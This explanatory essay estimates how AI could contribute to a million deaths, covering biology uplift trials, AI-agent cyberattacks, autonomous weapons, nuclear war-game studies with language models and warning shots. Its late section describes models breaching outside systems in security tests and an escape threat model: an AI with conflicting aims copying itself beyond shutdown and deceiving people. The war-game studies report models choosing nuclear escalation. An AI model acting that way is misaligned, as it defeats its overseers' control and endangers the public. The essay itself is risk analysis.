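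AI already helps beginners a good deal with biology tasks they can do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of such tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Earlier experiments, including one with OpenAI's GPT-4, found no significant improvement in people's answers about biological threats or in their written attack plans.

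The trial also leaves out skilled users. The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, makes a related point in a post for METR (2026). Whether AI helps a team of experts design something new is a separate question that is harder to test, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

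### Is lack of skill a lasting barrier?

Sceptics think much of this discussion overrates information. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a critical review of the early experiments, stresses that biological knowledge is only one of the things needed to cause harm. An attacker also needs equipment, materials, practical skill and a way to avoid being caught. In the novices' trial, Hong and colleagues made some of this easier than it would be in reality. They supplied a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. Even so, about 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks.

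The barrier that sceptics cite most often is "tacit knowledge", meaning practical skill that is hard to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by three SecureBio scientists and their colleagues, argues that the term conflates basic laboratory skills with the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. Beginners can learn the basic skills in weeks, and teenagers regularly do. The judgment takes years to develop, but the paper argues that a dangerous outcome may not require it.

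The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people without AI completed one of the three tasks, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on practical skill. But hardly anyone completed all three in eight weeks. The study of the participants' conversations suggests that some failures that looked like clumsiness began with bad advice. On balance, practical skill seems to be a weaker barrier than the sceptics believed, and better models will probably weaken it further.

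They have a stronger argument about access to materials, because better advice does not by itself provide a laboratory. Checks on who can buy dangerous materials would still be useful even if AI made everyone a competent technician. The five people who succeeded with only the internet also show that some beginners could already do this kind of work without AI, so attacks must be rare partly because hardly anyone wants to carry one out.

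### What the companies say and what their tests show

The heads of the AI companies are more worried than the sceptics. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost all the AI leaders its journalists ask in private name a deadly pathogen as the risk that troubles them most, although Axios calls this plausible rather than likely. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta signed an open letter that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and called for more safeguards. The agreement among rivals is notable, but it doesn't show how likely they think an attack is.

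Their companies' tests are more specific. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In its September 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The lower threshold also matters here, because an existing pathogen could kill millions of people.

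The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts, found that several companies added safeguards to the previous generation of models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out the possibility" of meaningful help to novices (quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework*, 2026). This is compatible with the trial, which used models from that year and found no clear benefit but couldn't rule one out.

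The same article, by a critic of the companies, faults an Anthropic model card for setting the company's highest level of concern at a fivefold uplift without giving a starting point. If the share of people who are capable rose from 20% to 100%, or from 0.1% to 0.5%, the increase would be fivefold either way, but the first would add 200 times as many capable people as the second.

Laboratory trials fall behind as new models are released. Righetti notes that four leading models came out while the novices' trial was running. Companies can at least test each new model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in OpenAI's November system card of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone. But a simulation cannot show how well a person would do with real equipment.

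In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that since December 2025 it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of these involved research to enhance dangerous viruses, though such research can have peaceful purposes. Anthropic did not consider the cases a sign of imminent attack. It was more concerned that people associated with hostile states "routinely evade" its access controls. If so, some of the people most able to benefit from AI are trained researchers, whom the trial of novices did not include.

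### From a yearly risk to millions of deaths

If the yearly risk stayed at 0.3% for 25 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 1 − 0.997²⁵, or about 7%. At 1.5% a year, it would be 1 − 0.985²⁵, or about 31%.

Both numbers are for epidemics that kill 100,000 people, and larger ones are presumably rarer. They also include accidents, such as a leak from a laboratory that never used AI, so neither is the probability that AI causes millions of deaths. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance, and biorisk experts 3%, that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, with or without AI. The probability of an epidemic that kills a million people should fall between the probabilities for 100,000 deaths and for a tenth of humanity.

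Part of the risk would exist without further AI advances. If that part is roughly 7%, AI adds about 24 percentage points in the 31% case. With the safeguards that lowered the yearly risk to 0.4%, the total over 25 years is just under 10%, and AI adds only two or three points. The yearly risk won't stay constant over that time, because AI, vaccines and screening will all change. The respondents also disagreed widely. In the second survey's first round, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1% a year, or 0.1% to 22% over 25 years.

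*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates deaths, but only from attacks by individuals or very small groups. Its model multiplies the number of people who could make a dangerous virus and avoid being stopped by the chance that such a person tries in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic (about 20%), and the number of people an epidemic would kill (about 2.5 million).

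Righetti then supposes that, in a trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus by ten percentage points, that an expert panel finds AI can help produce satisfactory attack plans, and that there are no new safeguards.

| Righetti's central estimates | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
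| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, because the model assigns newly capable people a lower chance of attacking than specialists. "Expected deaths" is an average. In nearly every year nobody would die, but in a rare year millions might. Multiplying 1% by 2.5 million gives 25,000 deaths, but the table's 14,000 is the midpoint of simulations that vary all the inputs together, and 90% of their results lie between about 1,200 and 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower estimates for the scenario with AI, a yearly chance of 0.6% and 8,000 expected deaths.

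The model also gives a rough probability of an epidemic that kills at least a million people. Righetti puts the toll of one epidemic at 100,000 to 10 million deaths, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is one million. If about half of the epidemics kill at least that many, the yearly chance of one is around 0.5% with such AI and below 0.1% without it. Over 25 years, the chance is about 12% with such AI and 2% without it. The reviewers' estimates would give about 7% and 1%. These figures leave out states and larger groups, but they also assume that AI meets both conditions for the whole period and that nobody responds with better safeguards.

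The mid-2025 models were not shown to meet the first condition. In the novices' trial, the AI group finished 1.4 points behind the other group, rather than ten points ahead, on tasks easier than making a whole virus. But the trial was so small that its margin of error just about includes a ten-point gain, and the newer models give better advice. Righetti puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million and proposes running one like it every six months. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding enough people who can run them well.

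## How else could AI kill millions, and would a smaller disaster prevent a larger one?

Unlike a pathogen, cyberattacks and drones don't multiply by themselves after release, so killing a million people with them would take an enormous operation. A nuclear war could kill that many within hours, but AI would have to help start one. An AI acting against its operators' wishes would probably have to use one of these same means.

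### Cyberattacks on power, water and hospitals

Attackers began using AI agents in large numbers in the autumn of 2026. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces a November FBI alert about ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model carry out most of a break-in by itself. Attackers have used it against energy and healthcare organizations, among others, and some gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. ARTEX's developer took it offline in October, but copies still circulate. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reports AI-enabled campaigns across several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a Trump administration order requires the term, as Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*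 (2026) explains.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, though the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency's head, Richard Horne, worries that AI can now find old weaknesses on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's November press release, *Cyber chief*, predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

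The harms in these alerts are mostly stolen data and hijacked accounts. To kill people, attackers would have to get from an office network into the equipment that runs pumps or power lines, shut it down, and keep it off until people died of cold, heat, thirst or lack of medical care. Keeping it off is the hardest part. When hackers cut off about 225,000 Ukrainian electricity customers in December 2015, staff went to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours.

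Past cyberattacks and power failures have killed far fewer than a million people. A 2024 ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company contributed to one patient's death, according to the hospital. Texas counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when more than four million homes and businesses lost power, many for days. After Hurricane Maria left much of Puerto Rico without electricity for months in 2017, researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in a population of about 3.3 million.

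That is 0.09% of the population, and it includes deaths from the hurricane's other damage. At the same rate, a failure would have to affect 1.1 billion people to kill a million. To kill a million in a country of 110 million, the death rate would have to be ten times as high.

It could be higher, because Puerto Rico received fuel, food and generators from outside, and in a country-wide failure fewer places could send help. Attackers who physically wrecked large transformers, which can take over a year to replace, might also keep the power off longer than the hurricane did. A failure that stopped water treatment and fuel deliveries across a large country for months could plausibly kill a million people, but no attacker has come close to causing such a failure.

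Few attackers would want to kill millions. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, and most of them want money or secrets. The main exception would be a war between major powers, where blackouts would be one cause of death among many. LEAP's forecasters also expected AI errors to cause infrastructure failures, but an error would usually affect one operator unless many depended on the same system.

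### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human operator. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that they could become weapons of mass destruction. It takes a million soldiers to fire a million rifles, but if small armed drones can find their own targets, a few people could launch a million of them. Unlike a nuclear weapon, the drones would leave buildings standing and could pick out victims by age, sex or ethnicity.

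The Rwandan genocide gives this argument some support. The killers needed little more than machetes and small arms, but the genocide required well over a hundred thousand participants. Governments that planned mass killings have always depended on people who might refuse, desert or reveal the plans, and autonomous weapons would reduce that dependence.

States can now mass-produce drones without much difficulty. Ukraine says it built about two million in 2024, though people still fly most of them. But Russia and Ukraine have both used enormous numbers of drones, and all the weapons in their war together have killed hundreds of thousands of people, not millions. Many drones miss, crash or hit equipment. If one in ten killed someone, a million deaths would take ten million drones. Somebody would also have to bring them close to the victims, because small battery-powered drones have a short range.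 Jamming the radio link doesn't stop a drone that flies itself, but nets, guns, walls and other drones can.

Delivery is therefore the most doubtful step in an attack on a country that can defend itself, and a terrorist group could hardly manage it. A government using drones against its own people or an occupied population would face few of these limits. It could plausibly kill a million people, although governments have killed millions in such circumstances without AI.

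Diplomats have discussed limits on these weapons at the United Nations since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers such as the US and Russia weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future rules will be legally binding.

### Nuclear war

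Even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill tens of millions of people, so the main uncertainty is how much AI would raise the chance of nuclear war.

The most direct danger would be a machine with the authority to launch nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of that decision. Other countries cannot easily check these promises, and a leader who had ten minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would technically be keeping them. But most governments have little reason to give up the decision. The most likely exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for that case.

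AI is more likely to be used for warning and advice. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. An AI might have recognized that the cause was sunlight reflecting off clouds, or it might have repeated the system's mistake more convincingly.

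Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could speed up a crisis, overwhelm leaders with information and magnify ordinary errors of judgment. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, is more hopeful that AI could help officials understand how conflicts escalate, but would also leave the decision to people. Better information could lower the risk, especially when leaders might mistake an accident for an attack. But they would have to know when to trust it, and nuclear crises are too rare to give them much practice.

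Several researchers have had language models play war games to see how they behave in a crisis. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes the newest game, in which models played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. When the models chose their own goals, they avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version had just a few runs.

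Earlier games had produced more escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider and colleagues, 2024), all five models escalated, though rarely as far as nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played 21 games as the leaders of rival superpowers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, anywhere from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

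| Share of each model's games | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. No model chose a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. This difference fits League and Dawson's suspicion that models escalate because of the game's goals and rules rather than a general disposition, although they say their own runs are too few to settle the question.

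Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Eight models answered questions based on 76 escalation scenarios, five times each, with different countries in the deciding role. Each model chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22% of its responses and to use nuclear weapons in under 2%. GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%, of games. GPT-5.2 used them in more than twice that share of Payne's games, so the format seems to matter a great deal.

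The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the US. This gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy. Some models also recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, a finding Jensen and colleagues report from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). That paper describes a board game in which launching is always the winning move.

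These choices are weak evidence of how governments would act. A model has nothing to lose when its imaginary country is destroyed, while real leaders have refrained from using nuclear weapons in war since August 1945. Games also reward players for doing something. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and newer models have replaced several of those they tested.

The studies are more relevant to advice, because officials might use such simulations to plan for a crisis. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) points out that a language model may determine both what a country attempts and what happens as a result, so a mistaken assumption can shape the whole exercise. Matlin argues against using these games in planning and policy unless their users can show, in a form others can audit, that the games are safe for that purpose.

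AI could also make nuclear war more likely without advising anyone, by helping states find each other's missiles. Deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack, so states put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find. If AI could locate these using satellite images and data from ocean sensors, an enemy might hope to destroy them all at once. A state that merely feared this might prepare to launch at the first warning, and a promise to keep humans in control of its weapons would not prevent that. But an attacker would have to find nearly all the missiles, since a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities, and the other side could use AI to improve its decoys and hiding places. For some years, the fear of such a strike may be more dangerous than the ability to carry one out.

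### AI acting against its operators' wishes

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

Much more would have to go wrong before such an incident killed a million people. The AI would need a lasting aim that conflicted with what people wanted, rather than a task it pursued too far. It would have to keep running after people noticed, perhaps by copying itself to computers that nobody could shut down in time. It would also need a way to kill, so it would face the problems with laboratories, drones and power grids described earlier. A very capable AI might solve some of these problems faster than human attackers could, or get people to solve them by paying and deceiving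 them. The lasting aim and the ability to survive a determined effort to stop it are the most doubtful of these conditions, and the test incidents provide little evidence of either.

The simplest reason such an AI might kill millions of people and then stop is that it lost. An AI strong enough to start an epidemic or a war might still be too weak to win the conflict that followed. A million deaths is therefore plausible if AI systems become dangerous before they become too powerful to defeat. Deaths could also be a side effect, for example if an AI took over resources that people depended on.

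Manifold's market *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* implies a 78% chance that this happens by 2100. I wouldn't put much weight on that figure, because the market is thinly traded and its rules add up deaths from separate incidents.

### Would a smaller disaster prevent a larger one?

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some of LEAP's forecasters doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters, often called warning shots, to bring in protective rules first. A smaller disaster probably will come first, since small disasters of most kinds are much more common than large ones, but how people will respond is harder to predict.

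Nuclear power is an encouraging example of accidents leading to reform. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no confirmed deaths, but US regulators tightened their rules and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments had agreed on treaties about reporting accidents and helping one another. These reforms did not prevent the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, where the plant's operator had failed to act on its own estimates of a tsunami larger than the plant was designed to withstand. Reactors are unusually easy to regulate, because they are few, expensive and hard to hide. AI software is much harder to recall, as the copies of ARTEX show.

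Covid-19 was a far larger warning, with at least seven million deaths by official counts, and the response was mixed. Scientists developed vaccines in under a year, but members of the World Health Organization didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. They did so without the United States and left the rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines for later.

The countries that learned from earlier outbreaks were mainly the ones that had been hit. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its law to allow faster approval of tests, and in 2020 it was testing widely for COVID-19 within weeks. Many countries that had escaped MERS were much slower.

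A smaller disaster can't help prevent a larger one if the larger one comes first. Cyberattacks and drone attacks can start small, but an epidemic or a nuclear war might kill millions the first time. A warning could also come too late. In a discussion on Manifold about what should count as a warning shot, one commenter thought that a disaster two years after AI could do scientists' work would come at least ten years too late. And a warning about one danger may do little to prevent others, since a blackout would probably lead to new rules for power companies but not for sellers of synthetic DNA.

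People may also disagree about the cause. Scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute whether Covid-19 came from animals or a laboratory, which makes it harder to agree on what to regulate. In a small example from the autumn of 2026, outages hit Microsoft platforms and several US agencies. According to Skinner, officials blamed technical problems for most of them, but the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident. After a disaster with many deaths, the AI company, the owner of the failed system and any government behind an attack would all have reasons to blame someone else.

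Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) asks whether the policy response to such an event would be insufficient. The crowd forecast was 75% with 23 forecasters and 80% with 34 in late 2025. The group is small, and people could reasonably disagree about what "insufficient" means. The question also assumes that AI has killed more than a million people, which is more likely if governments are bad at managing AI. The 80% may therefore be too pessimistic as a forecast of how today's governments would respond to a smaller disaster.

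Governments might also act before anyone dies. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

A smaller disaster can prevent a larger one only if several things happen in turn. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the smaller disaster comes first, a 60% chance that people then agree on AI's role in it, and a 50% chance that the resulting rules stop the larger one. That would reduce the risk of the larger disaster by 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. These numbers are illustrative, but all three would have to be high to remove most of the risk. Forecasters who expect protective rules have presumably lowered their estimates already, so lowering them again for the same reason would count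 the effect twice.
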